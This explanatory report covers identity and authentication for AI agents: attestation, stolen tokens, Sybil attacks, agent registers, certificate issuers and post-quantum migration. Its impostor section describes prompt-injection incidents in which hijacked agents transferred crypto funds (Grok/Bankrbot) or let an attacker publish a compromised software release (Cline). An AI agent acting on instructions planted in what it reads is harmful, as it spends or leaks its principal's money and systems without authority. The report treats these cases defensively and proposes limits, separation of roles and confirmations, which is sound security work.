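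Outsiders also have trouble checking the makers' work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security analysis of Nvidia's protected computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how it worked before they could assess it. Independent inspection uncovered serious faults in 2025 and 2026, so a regulator could reasonably require makers to publish enough documentation for such inspection before it relies on their attestation.

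Requiring hardware proof may shut out older and unusual machines. Nvidia's release notes for its protected mode cover Hopper and Blackwell chips, with minimum versions for the firmware and other software. An operator with older chips may run good software but have no way to prove it. If someone modifies an open-source operating system, her TPM can report the measurements accurately, but no verifier has a matching value for a system that only she uses. Something similar already happens on phones, where some banking apps won't run on GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, even on genuine hardware.

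Birkholz and colleagues mention that relying parties can give such machines reduced access instead of excluding them. The railway could let any agent read timetables, require Ana's approval for a purchase from an unattested machine, and demand hardware evidence only from operators that store thousands of customers' payment details. This would put the burden on the companies best able to afford it.

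The privacy objection is strongest when the agent runs on a personal device. Evidence can reveal which software Ana uses and whether it has known weaknesses, which would help an attacker choose a target. A key that never changes could also let several shops recognise her laptop and combine their records. TianoCore's documentation forbids recording serial numbers or private information in TPM registers, which offers some protection. But each chip has a unique endorsement key, so anyone who sees it can recognise the machine.

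Direct Anonymous Attestation addresses this by letting a machine prove that it belongs to a large group of genuine machines without revealing which one it is. The IETF's working group on attestation is preparing a specification that fits the method into the group's existing architecture. As with anonymous credentials for bots, anonymity makes it harder to hold individual machines accountable. The railway could reject machines that fail the check, but it would find it harder to ban the one that had bought 500 tickets to resell.

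## What happens when an agent is copied, faked or hijacked?

An impostor may be a fake agent using a trusted name, an attacker using a stolen credential, a copy of a genuine agent, or a genuine agent following an outsider's instructions. A check that works well against one of these can be useless against another.

### A counterfeit OpenAI release

In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found malicious code in one of the most popular downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the files posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The impostor had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. On Windows computers, the files installed a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging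 Face removed the files after HiddenLayer reported them.

The download page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, so they are a poor measure of how many people the program harmed. 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the files had names that looked automatically generated. Developers who believed the files were genuine because they seemed popular were probably relying on numbers the impostor had faked.

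No check proved who had published the files. A person reading the name might not notice that "Open-OSS" isn't OpenAI. If OpenAI signs a release, a developer's software can refuse any file under OpenAI's name that lacks OpenAI's signature.

This counterfeit was a model, not a working agent, but agents also pick up components from public directories. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, recommends that publishers sign their tools so that agents can check where a tool came from before using it. It cites British research on tools for agents, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. As agents write more of these tools, a directory can fill up with software that no person has reviewed.

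### Stolen credentials

A thief who steals an agent's credential can use the agent's access without forging anything. In August 2025, thieves used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies use for sales. Drift's customers had given it access to their records at Salesforce, which stores customer data for businesses. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves exported large amounts of data from 8 August until at least 18 August, then searched it for more passwords and keys. According to CyberScoop, Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

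The tokens were real, so Salesforce had no reason to refuse the requests. Salesforce and Drift's owner, Salesloft, revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the theft began. Investigators later found that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to get into a very small number of Google email accounts. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the agent as compromised.

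Proof-of-possession tokens would have stopped the thieves unless they had also obtained the matching private key. A limit on how many records Drift could export in a day would have reduced the loss and might have exposed the theft sooner. Short-lived access tokens offer limited protection because many agents also hold a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens without asking the customer again. A thief who has the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until somebody revokes it.

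A single leak can also expose the credentials of many agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that in January 2026 the security company's researchers found that outsiders could read the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The database contained 1.5 million agents' tokens, and anyone with a token could post and send messages as that agent. Outsiders could read the database because it lacked access rules, which Moltbook finished adding a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Wiz doesn't report that anyone misused the tokens.

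Some agents had sent each other keys for OpenAI's services in private messages, so Moltbook's mistake also put OpenAI accounts at risk. More leaks followed that year. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reported that thieves can use stolen login sessions for AI services to skip the extra login step that many accounts require. In October the makers of the coding agent OpenCode told users to revoke their keys after a breach that may have affected 1.4% of them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

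### Copies and fake crowds

A hardware-bound key prevents a copied agent from signing requests on another machine, but it doesn't stop an operator from running many agents, each with its own key. The operator can then pose as many different operators, even though every agent's signature is valid. This is called a Sybil attack.

Moltbook shows how easily one person can acquire many identities. Its 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. The site didn't limit registrations or check whether an "agent" was an AI. Reid and colleagues treat this as some evidence of fabricated identities, but the average doesn't show how many owners meant to deceive anyone. The likes on Hugging Face are a clearer example of fabricated identities because they made malicious files look trustworthy.

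Suppose a marketplace for booking agents shows the average rating of each one. Twenty real customers give an agent an average of 2 stars out of 5. Its operator then registers 180 more agents, and each of them gives it 5 stars. The average becomes

(20 × 2 + 180 × 5) / 200 = 4.7.

Reid and colleagues propose tying each agent to a human principal in a way that other agents and services can see. The marketplace would then know that 180 of the ratings came from one person. If it counted them as a single rating, the average would be

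(20 × 2 + 1 × 5) / 21 ≈ 2.1.

It could also discard that rating because the operator is rating its own agent, which would bring the average back to 2. The proposal also needs a rule that each person can get only one basic credential. Otherwise the operator could invent a separate principal for each of its 180 agents.

The main obstacle is that nobody issues such credentials on a large scale. Reid and colleagues compare the situation with website certificates, which became nearly universal after the organisation Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically. Agents have no equivalent, and people who run agents on their own computers have no company to vouch for them. As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues knew of no reputation system in use that could resist Sybil attacks. They also warn that language models tend to give praise more weight than criticism when summarising reviews,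 which makes fake praise more effective.

Good credentials would not stop an operator from paying 180 real people to rate its agent, as some online sellers already do with product reviews. But that would cost much more than registering 180 agents.

The proposal could also reduce privacy if every service learned who was behind every agent. But the marketplace only needs to know that two agents have the same principal, so all of Ana's agents could share one pseudonym on its site and use it nowhere else.

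Tying agents to principals doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over other people's agents, because those agents do have different principals. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Cui and Du in which a few agents controlled by an attacker joined a debate with other agents and, by arguing confidently, drew them towards the answer the attacker wanted.

### Genuine agents that follow an outsider's instructions

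In a prompt injection, an agent reads hostile text and acts on it as if it were an instruction from its principal. A language model receives both Ana's request and the contents of a web page as text, and cannot reliably distinguish which words have her authority. This makes prompt injection partly an identity problem. Although the bank can authenticate Ana's agent, the agent cannot reliably verify who wrote each sentence it reads.

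One such attack in May 2026 involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker's message led the two agents to transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that Bankrbot treated Grok's public reply as an order to pay, and that nobody had stolen a private key.

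Bankrbot correctly identified the message as coming from Grok's account, but it did not check that someone entitled to spend the money had asked for the transfer. Bankrbot's founder said that no one at xAI, the company behind Grok, administered the wallet, so there may have been no one to ask. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about 80% of the money came back and the rest was in dispute. A cap on transfers would have reduced the loss even without a person to approve them.

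A hijacked agent can also give an attacker control of a much larger system. Cline, an AI coding tool, used a bot to sort problem reports from the public. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed on 9 February that hostile text in a report could hijack the bot and compromise Cline's software releases. Eight days later, an unknown attacker used the flaw to publish an unauthorized version of Cline. For about eight hours, every developer who updated the tool also got an unrequested second agent, OpenClaw.

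This release reached developers through Cline's usual channel, so checking the publisher's name wouldn't have exposed it, though that check would have exposed the false OpenAI files. Cline lacked a barrier between a bot that read strangers' messages and the credentials for publishing software. Cline revoked the compromised token and removed the bot's workflow, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Cline also stopped using long-lived tokens to publish its software.

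Reid and colleagues recommend a similar separation inside agent systems. One agent reads untrusted text and can only pass a paraphrase to a second agent, which can act. Hostile text might still distort the paraphrase, but it can't trigger a payment directly. They also suggest filters, which they expect to catch most but not all hostile text. A service must therefore assume that some of the genuine agents it deals with are under someone else's control.

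### Which checks work against which impostors?

The table assumes that the service applies each check properly.

| Impostor | Unsigned broadcast | Signed requests | Delegated grants | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit under a trusted name | Does not help | Stops | Limits | Limits |
| Thief with a stolen credential | Does not help | Limits | Limits | Stops |
| Copy of a genuine agent | Does not help | Does not help | Limits | Limits |
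| Hijacked genuine agent | Does not help | Does not help | Limits | Does not help |

Unsigned broadcasts, such as ADS-B messages, don't help against any of these impostors because anyone can send any identity.

Signed requests stop a counterfeit if the service knows the real operator's web address and refuses unsigned requests that use the operator's name. They also make a stolen token useless to a thief who doesn't have the private key. A thief who has the key can sign requests until the operator withdraws the key and services notice. A copy that holds the key and a hijacked agent both produce valid signatures.

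Delegated grants don't completely stop any of the four kinds of impostor, but they limit what each can do. A counterfeit gets only what it can trick Ana into approving. A thief or hijacker can do only what her grant allows, and only until it expires or she cancels it. Copies together can't spend more than the original could, as long as the service keeps a running total for the grant.

Hardware attestation stops a thief from using a hardware-bound credential on another machine, but an intruder inside the agent's own server can still use the credential there. Attestation is weaker against counterfeits because the counterfeiter may own the machine and be able to forge the evidence. It is also weaker against copies because one machine can run many of them and an operator can buy more machines. A hijacked agent passes attestation because its software hasn't changed.

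### Limits on the action itself

A service can set its own limits even if the agent presents no grant, or no identity at all. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and businesses, recommends three checks on every request with serious consequences. The service checks who sent the request and what the person allowed, then applies its own limits regardless of the answers. These limits include a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action.

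One diagram in the briefing includes a rule that an agent without a signature should not get in. This rule can work for a channel reserved for agents, but an agent in Ana's own browser gets in the same way she does. Loosemore accepts this and advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a human performed the action. In that case, only one of the three checks still works, which is the service's own limits.

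Suppose Ana's bank allows payments of up to $300 a day from her account without a fresh confirmation. A web page hijacks her agent on Monday and she notices on Wednesday evening. The most she can lose is

$300 × 3 days = $900.

The bank has to enforce the cap itself, because a hijacked agent may ignore any limit in its instructions. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, from the law firm Ashfords, lists other limits a payment system can apply, including approved payees, how often an agent may pay and how long its permission lasts. Restricting payees is especially useful against hijacking. If the agent can pay only companies Ana has chosen, an attacker might make it pay her electricity bill twice but couldn't have the money sent to their own account.

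Caps on individual accounts don't limit the bank's total loss. If one web page hijacked 10,000 customers' agents, the agents could send away $3 million a day without breaking anyone's cap. The bank also needs a way to pause payments when many accounts suddenly do the same unusual thing. Reid and colleagues compare such measures to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock markets, and warn that deciding when they should trip is hard. In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to limit agents' access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

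A fresh confirmation is worth little if the agent can give it, for example by clicking a "yes" button the bank shows in the browser that Ana's agent is operating. The bank should instead ask Ana to approve the payment on her phone. Fortune (2026) suggests that a bank transfer or the release of medical records could trigger such a request. The bank would have to keep these requests rare enough that Ana still reads them.

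Confirmation can also catch mistakes by agents that nobody has attacked. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, then realises during the negotiations that it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit, but the agent checked it only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. Asking the company to confirm the deal before agreeing to it would have prevented this.

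Receipts help people notice a problem sooner. If Ana had received one for each payment on Monday and acted on it that day, she would have lost at most $300 instead of $900. The bank should send receipts directly to her, since a hijacked agent could hide or change them. They should also cover refused requests. Fortune's example is a receipt showing a user that her agent tried to buy something and the shop blocked the purchase because she had not authorized it.

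The service also needs records that an intruder can't alter. The thieves in the Drift case deleted some traces of their searches, but Salesforce's logs survived, so companies could still look for evidence of what had happened to their data.

The easiest way to make a payment reversible is to delay it. Reid and colleagues recommend a clearance period before a transaction becomes final. For example, Ana's bank might hold the first payment to any new payee for 24 hours. This would be a nuisance if she needed a plumber urgently, but it would give her time to cancel a payment she never wanted.

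If the money has already gone, the bank may still be able to compensate her. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, points to Britain's rules for when a fraudster tricks a customer into sending a payment. The customer's payment company must usually refund up to £85,000 and split the cost equally with the company that received the payment. Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat fraud involving agents in a similar way, but they had not yet given guidance on this.

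Loosemore does not know whether the approach that works for payments will also work for benefits, health or housing. Reversal is the hardest part to apply in those areas. Once a hijacked agent has sent a medical record to a stranger, a hospital can't take it back the way a bank can refund a payment. The hospital therefore has to get the patient's confirmation before releasing the record.

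## What do regulators require, and what would a register of agents need?

Some regulators require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but not to say which agent it is or who runs it. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues compared the main rules and guidelines in the EU, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore, and none of those they list requires an operator to register or license each agent. If Ana's agent phones a hotel in Lisbon to book a room, the receptionist has a right to know that the caller is an AI system, but she has no official list in which to look up the agent's operator.

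### American guidance is at an early stage

The United States has no federal law on AI identity, according to Otsuka and colleagues. Since 2019 California has forbidden companies to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A company can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot.

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues published a concept paper for NIST that asked the public which details an agent's identity should include, how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys, and how they could keep tamper-proof logs. The paper doesn't set any rules. It suggested three possible demonstrations, all within an organisation, with agents that help office staff, analyse security data, or write and release software. The first phase leaves out external agents, so it would not help the hotel.

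NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the programme entry for a 10 November talk on how the feedback had shaped the project. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in NIST's series on agent identity, appeared two weeks before that talk. By mid-November the NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but had not yet published a draft project description. In the first post of the series, NIST wrote that the secure method for consumers' agents must also be the easy one, or people will keep sharing their passwords.

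In August Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer, called for a common identity system for AI agents, people and devices. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the idea to a digital birth certificate. Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies, and that his office planned to begin pilots in the autumn. Those pilots would run inside government, where someone already has the power to enrol every agent.

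### Europe requires disclosure

The EU's AI Act helps the receptionist more. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of AI systems meant to deal directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Ana's agent therefore has to tell the receptionist that it is an AI. If it books through the hotel's website instead, there may be no person to inform.

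*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who know they are dealing with AI may still not know which system it is. They can't tell whether it is unusually easy to trick, and they may not know whom to hold responsible if it causes harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that identifiers could become part of the duty to inform people, but Article 50 doesn't currently require them.

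EU countries must also offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. A wallet is an app that people and organisations can use to prove their identity and other facts, such as a professional qualification. The scheme doesn't cover agents, but Ana could use her wallet to prove who she is when she enrols an agent or gives it permission.

### Britain, Singapore and China

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, has called for clearer rules on digital verification, according to *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* (Liang, 2026). Liang connects this request with the questions that agents raise about authorization, delegation and liability.

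Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. It also advises giving each agent its own identity, tied to whoever supervises it. Otsuka and colleagues list a 2025 document from Singapore's cybersecurity agency that treats identity spoofing as a threat and includes authentication controls.

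Since September 2025, China has legally required labels on AI-generated content, including hidden data in the file that identify the company providing the service. An investigator can use these data to trace a fake photograph to a company, but the data don't identify an agent that makes a phone call or a payment. Otsuka and colleagues also list draft rules on "virtual humans" that would ban using them to bypass identity checks.

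China also has one of the closest things to a register of agents. Companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator, which publishes lists of them. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems. However, thousands of people may run their agents on one listed service. If the receptionist found the service on a list, she would learn which company provided it but not who had told the agent to call her.

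### Who should enrol?

Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one user's continuous session. Sessions of the same model can behave differently if one user gives harmful instructions or an attacker hijacks one of the sessions.

A central register of instances would be enormous. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, cite figures from CrewAI, a platform for building agents, which runs more than 100,000 groups of cooperating agents a day. If each group had only two agents and every run created new ones, this platform alone would add

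100,000 × 2 × 365 = 73 million entries a year.

Registering operators and letting them number their own agents would be more practical. Chan and colleagues' identifier format would suit this because it has one part for the system and another for the instance. An official register could list each operator and its systems, while the operator kept the list of instances. If the receptionist reported a call, the register would show which operator should receive her complaint, and that operator could find the session.

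The operator would also need rules for agents that change or multiply. Chan and colleagues suggest these:

- If a user reopens a saved session, it keeps its old ID because its history still matters.
- If a session splits into two branches, each gets a new ID with a link to the original.
- If a user combines several agents into one, the combination gets a new ID with links to its parts.
- If someone retrains a system on extra data, the result gets a new system number with a link to the old one.

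A user could avoid these links by manually copying the contents of an old session into a new one. Operators could look for similar sessions, but they would have to inspect what their users write, and Chan and colleagues would reserve such inspection for high-stakes uses.

They also recommend requiring IDs only where agents can have a large effect, such as by moving large sums or contacting people. Other services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests. Starting with high-stakes uses seems right, because a missing ID matters most there.

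### What should an entry contain?

Chan and colleagues would begin with three things: a description of the system, a record of incidents that involved it, and links to the agents that created this agent or that it created. An ID could also contain certificates from auditors. Different people need different parts of this information, so a register might divide access like this:

| Information | Who can see it |
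|---|---|
| The operator's name and contact details | Anyone |
| Description of the system and its known incidents | Anyone |
| The agent's ID and certificates | Whoever the agent deals with |
| Links to parent agents and sub-agents | The operator and investigators |
| The principal's identity | The operator or a trusted intermediary, and the authorities when the law allows it |

The links would help most when one agent creates many others. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a fraudster's agent creates sub-agents at several operators and has them make scam calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and ask its operator who the user is. Chan and colleagues concede that police might find the user without IDs by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

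An ID also has to resist three kinds of fraud. An encrypted connection prevents an attacker from altering the ID on its way to the hotel, and a digital signature prevents an attacker from inventing an ID and attributing it to an honest operator. To prevent an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the operator has to tie the ID cryptographically to what the agent sends. The receptionist can't check any of this by ear, so the phone company would have to do it and display the result on her phone.

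Even a genuine entry may be wrong. Chan and colleagues found that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's published description. A register would therefore need regular audits, or entries that expire unless the operator confirms them.

### When an issuer fails

Somebody has to check operators before they enrol, issue their credentials and revoke those credentials when necessary. Certificate authorities have done this for websites for decades, and browsers contain a list of the authorities they accept.

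In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Investigators later found that users at about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it didn't warn the public. The Google certificate became public in late August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the issuers allowed for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it.

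Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Dutch government websites depended on DigiNotar, so Microsoft, at the government's request, delayed its update in the Netherlands for about a week to keep them working.

Large issuers are hard to remove for the same reason. In 2017 Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lost confidence in Symantec, then one of the biggest issuers. They phased out its certificates over about a year to give websites time to replace them. In 2020 the free issuer Let's Encrypt found a software error that affected about 3 million certificates. Industry rules gave it five days to revoke them, but it left more than a million in place because revoking them would have disrupted the websites still using them.

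A register of agents should therefore have several issuers and require each to report break-ins promptly. It also needs a plan for moving honest operators to a new issuer if theirs fails. Short-lived credentials would make the move easier, because operators would already have software that replaces credentials automatically.

Someone must also have the power to remove a bad issuer. Browser makers could act against DigiNotar because almost everyone used one of their browsers. Agents have no equivalent of the browser makers, so a regulator or a group of large relying parties, such as banks and phone companies, would have to decide which issuers to accept.

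The rules for revoking an operator's credential should depend on the cause. If a thief has copied the operator's key, the issuer should cancel it at once and provide a new one. If people accuse the operator's agents of misconduct, the operator should get a chance to respond, because an impostor may have used the operator's ID. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to challenge a faulty ID system. They argue that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

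### How public logs expose bad certificates

DigiNotar's false certificates went unnoticed partly because nobody outside the company could see what it had issued. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed in response to such failures, makes this information public:

1. The issuer sends each new certificate to public logs, which anyone can read.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt.
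3. The browser refuses a certificate that arrives without receipts. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since 2018.
4. Website owners watch the logs for certificates in their name that they didn't request.

The log needs a way to prove that it contains a certificate without sending its entire contents. Suppose it has four certificates with the hashes *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub>. The log's software combines them in pairs:

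*h*<sub>12</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>), *h*<sub>34</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>4</sub>), *r* = *H*(*h*<sub>12</sub>, *h*<sub>34</sub>)

The log's operator signs *r*. To check that the third certificate is in the log, an auditor hashes it to get *h*<sub>3</sub>, obtains *h*<sub>4</sub> and *h*<sub>12</sub> from the log, and calculates *r*. If the result matches the signed value, the certificate is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a million certificates needs about 20. If someone deletes or alters an entry, *r* changes. Auditors also have to compare the signed values they receive, because a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different people.

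The logs contributed to Symantec's downfall as a certificate issuer. In September 2015 Google noticed a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Symantec had created it during a test. Further checks uncovered more than 2,000 other test certificates that Symantec should not have issued.

Logs don't prevent an issuer from making a false certificate, and they help only if somebody monitors them. An operator of booking agents could watch the logs for credentials issued in its name, as Google did. A public log of every agent and its principal would let anyone study what people use agents for, so a register should log operators' credentials but not principals' names.

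### State, industry or decentralised?

A government has an advantage in running a register because it already holds company records and can punish operators that lie. But its powers mostly stop at the border, and it might want to use the register to watch people.

Industry issuers can move faster. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*, reports that GLEIF, FIDO and the biometrics company iProov are among those building ways to verify agents and obtain people's approval. But many issuers earn fees from the companies they approve, so they lose money when they refuse an applicant. This arrangement can work badly, as it did with TRUSTe. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* recommends overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they check applicants.

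A third option is the decentralised identifier (DID), which an agent's owner can create without asking a registrar. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that central registration is a poor fit for agents because operators can copy and retire them at machine speed, on platforms that don't trust one another.

| | State register | Industry issuers | Decentralised identifiers |
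|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enrol | Whoever the law admits | Customers who accept the issuer's terms | Anyone who can make a key |
| Proof of legal identity | Government records | The issuer's own checks | Needs a separate issuer |
| Who can cancel an entry | A public authority | The issuer | Whoever controls the key |
| Who pays | Taxpayers or operators | Operators or relying parties | Whoever creates the identifier |
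| Main weakness | Limited reach abroad | Conflicts of interest | Cheap false identities |

### How AgentDID works

AgentDID, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, shows what decentralised identifiers can and can't replace. If Ana's agent and the hotel's booking agent both used it, they would go through these steps:

1. Ana's software creates a pair of keys and registers a DID on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. The DID leads to a document containing the public key.
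2. An issuer checks a claim about the agent, such as which operator runs it, and signs a credential.
3. The hotel's agent sends a fresh nonce. Ana's agent signs the credential together with the nonce to prevent replay.
4. The hotel's agent looks up the public key on the blockchain and checks both the agent's signature and the issuer's.
5. The hotel's agent also asks for evidence of the agent's present condition, such as its context and workload, because a credential issued last week may no longer describe it.

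Xu and colleagues tested the system on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Delays were a matter of seconds and fees were less than a dollar, though the dollar figure is an estimate because Sepolia's currency has no market value. If all 73 million agents from the earlier calculation registered separately at 50 cents each, the total cost would be $36.5 million a year. An operator could reduce its share by registering one DID for itself and giving its agents short-lived credentials that aren't stored on the blockchain.

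The paper's title calls the system "trustless", but its security analysis depends on issuers doing their job correctly. A DID proves only that the same key is in use as before. The hotel still relies on the issuer to confirm that the key belongs to a real travel company, so a careless issuer would do as much damage here as on the web. DIDs remove the registrar's power to delete someone's identifier, but if Ana loses her only key, there may be no registrar to help her recover it.

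Ramil and colleagues describe how a fraudster can register a valid DID, build up a good reputation and then secretly replace the agent's model with a harmful one. They propose recording a fingerprint of the model and comparing the agent's behaviour with its past performance. The behavioural comparison could catch a crude substitution, but it might also flag a legitimate update.

The best arrangement seems to be a mixture in which several competing issuers check operators under public supervision, and the operators issue IDs to their own agents. DIDs could serve as the format for those IDs, but issuers would still need to check who the operator is.

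### Small developers

If an identity check costs each operator $500 a year, a company with 10,000 agents pays 5 cents per agent, while a student with one agent pays $500. The student also may not have a registered company. If services refused unregistered agents, she would have to use a large operator's agent instead of her own. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest modelling a service on Let's Encrypt and having it work directly with the agents' software.

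Let's Encrypt can be cheap because it checks only whether an applicant controls a website, which software can do in seconds. Confirming a person's legal identity takes more work. A register could therefore offer a free basic entry to anyone who can prove control of a website or a key, and require a full identity check only for agents that handle large sums or phone many people. Donations and sponsorship fund Let's Encrypt. The banks and phone companies that benefit from the full checks could help pay for them, so that operators wouldn't bear the whole cost.

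Services can still treat holders of free entries badly. Chan and colleagues warn that if IDs contain information about users, services may rank people by it. A service might refuse all users of a cheap operator, including the honest ones, because fraud is more common among them.

### Agents from abroad and on private computers

A government can't easily inspect an agent running on a server abroad or on a laptop in someone's home. NIST notes that agents running locally make it hard to keep a central record of identities even within one company.

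Governments can more easily place the duty on services inside their own country. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require certain important services, such as banks, to obtain IDs from the agents they deal with. If Ana's agent runs in Brazil, Portuguese law may not apply to its operator, but it does apply to the phone company that connects the call to the hotel.

American phone companies already enforce a register in this way. A federal database lists providers that have plans against illegal automated calls, and phone companies must refuse calls that come directly from a provider not listed there. The rule also covers foreign providers that send calls using American numbers. In August 2025 the Federal Communications Commission removed more than 1,200 providers from the database for failing to meet its requirements. Nuisance calls have continued, but the commission can cut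 off a foreign provider even though it has no power over that provider abroad.

Countries would also have to agree on whose issuers to accept for agents. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent following the EU's transparency rules may break China's labelling rules, so operators can't assume that approval in one place will count in another.

None of this works against an agent that pretends to be human or uses someone else's ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes separate channels for agents. These could require IDs and offer faster service in return, which gives honest operators a reason to enrol. People may also lend their IDs or use them to obtain things for others, which Chan and colleagues compare to an adult buying alcohol for a minor.

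### Could a register become a surveillance tool?

An ID that stays the same at every service can be used for tracking, like a tracking cookie or a permanent hardware key. Ana's hotel, her pharmacy and a job site could use it to combine their records about her. Chan and colleagues add that attackers could steal an operator's list of users, or an overreaching government could demand it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Leaked activity records could also show attackers which agents are worth hijacking.

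Giving the agent a different ID at each service would protect Ana, but it would also make a malfunctioning agent harder to stop. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, an agent floods several websites with messages. Each site reports the same ID to the operator, which sees the pattern and shuts the agent down. If the agent had a different ID at each site, the reports would seem to be about different agents.

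The operator can solve this by keeping a private list of which IDs belong to the same agent. It could still link the agent's activity across websites, but the websites couldn't combine their records. The law would need to limit how long the operator keeps the list and who can demand it. If a government could search every operator's list without a court order, using different IDs would offer little protection from the state.

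### Changing the signature algorithm

A register may have to last for decades, but a signature method that is safe today may not stay safe that long. At the start of December 2026, unpublished discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch away from current cryptography. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

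The replacements could weaken too. ML-DSA, an American signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers, relies on the difficulty of mathematical problems about lattices. In November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack doesn't break ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards.

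Past changes of cryptographic algorithms have been slow. In 2005, researchers described an attack on SHA-1, a hash function widely used in web certificates. Issuers could still use SHA-1 in new certificates until the end of 2015, and Chrome accepted some SHA-1 certificates until January 2017.

A register could prepare for a change like this:

1. Each entry states which algorithm each key uses and has room for more than one key.
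2. During the changeover, agents sign with both the old algorithm and the new one.
3. If an operator's entry lists a new key, services that can check the new signature insist on it. Otherwise an impostor who had broken the old algorithm could simply leave the new signature out.
4. After a date announced in advance, services refuse the old algorithm.

The new signatures are also much larger. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, whereas the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420. In a chain of five delegations, the signatures alone would grow from 320 bytes to 12,100, exceeding the 8-kilobyte limit on many web servers. Services would need shorter chains or another way to send the credentials.

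Old evidence also needs protection. If someone breaks the algorithm that Ana used to sign a payment mandate in 2026, a forger could later produce a false mandate with a 2026 date. The register could prevent this by recording hashes of important documents in a public log and signing the log with a new algorithm before the old one is broken. Operators that keep their agents' decentralized identifiers on Ethereum can't finish moving to a new algorithm until Ethereum replaces the elliptic-curve signatures it uses to authorize transactions.

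## Who answers for what an agent did?

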